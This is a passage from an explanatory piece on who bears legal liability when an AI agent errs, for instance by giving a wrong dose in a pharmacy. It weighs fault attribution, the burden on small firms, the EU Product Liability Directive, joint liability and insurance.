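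Their experiments also do not measure blame. The researchers built monitors that read an agent's early steps and predict whether it will fail, and these did much better than chance on four sets of tasks. In a web-browsing example, one warning sign was a badly aimed search, which the researchers attributed to whoever had made the agent's search skill. That attribution was their own interpretation, because the experiments did not test what would have happened if that party had acted differently.

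In simpler disputes, a court could often still divide the fault reasonably well without a formula if the companies kept records of what the pharmacy's own log would lack, such as the model version and the builder's instructions.

### The cost to small firms

Companies and investors object that broad liability would fall hardest on small firms. A builder with £50,000 in assets could be 10 percent at fault and still face a £90,000 bill if the other defendants were bankrupt. Nguyen and colleagues concede that their proposal could slow innovation by small developers and deployers, but think the stronger incentive for safety is worth it. They don't measure either effect. Kretschmer and colleagues warn that heavy liability for developers favours large companies, which can absorb legal risks more easily, and may steer development towards uses where the developer has little to lose. Hu and colleagues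 answer a similar objection to record-keeping by arguing that a lack of trust is what holds back the use of agents. Better records might increase trust, but a firm with five employees would still have to pay for them.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that uses a small firm's software can agree not to seek to recover compensation from that firm. This helps small firms that supply large ones. In the pharmacy case, the small builder is buying from a large developer, so it would benefit only if the pharmacy counted as a manufacturer and agreed to such a term. Even then, the customer could still claim directly from the builder.

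Exempting small firms from liability would move the cost to the people they injure. Schneier also objects that companies are already liable for their employees' mistakes, so excusing AI mistakes would reward companies for replacing employees with AI. But joint liability can make a careful small firm reluctant to work with a careless or poorly funded one, because it might have to pay the other firm's share. This reluctance may be desirable if the firm can check its partners, but the liability may be unfair if the firm has only one supplier to choose from.

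Insurance could reduce the burden. If 1,000 builders insured themselves together and expected one £90,000 claim a year among them, each would pay £90 a year plus a share of the insurer's costs. For now, incident records are so incomplete that insurers have little basis for such an estimate, and early policies could be expensive or exclude medical advice. Before signing a contract, a pharmacy can still ask to see the builder's policy and check whether it covers wrong doses.
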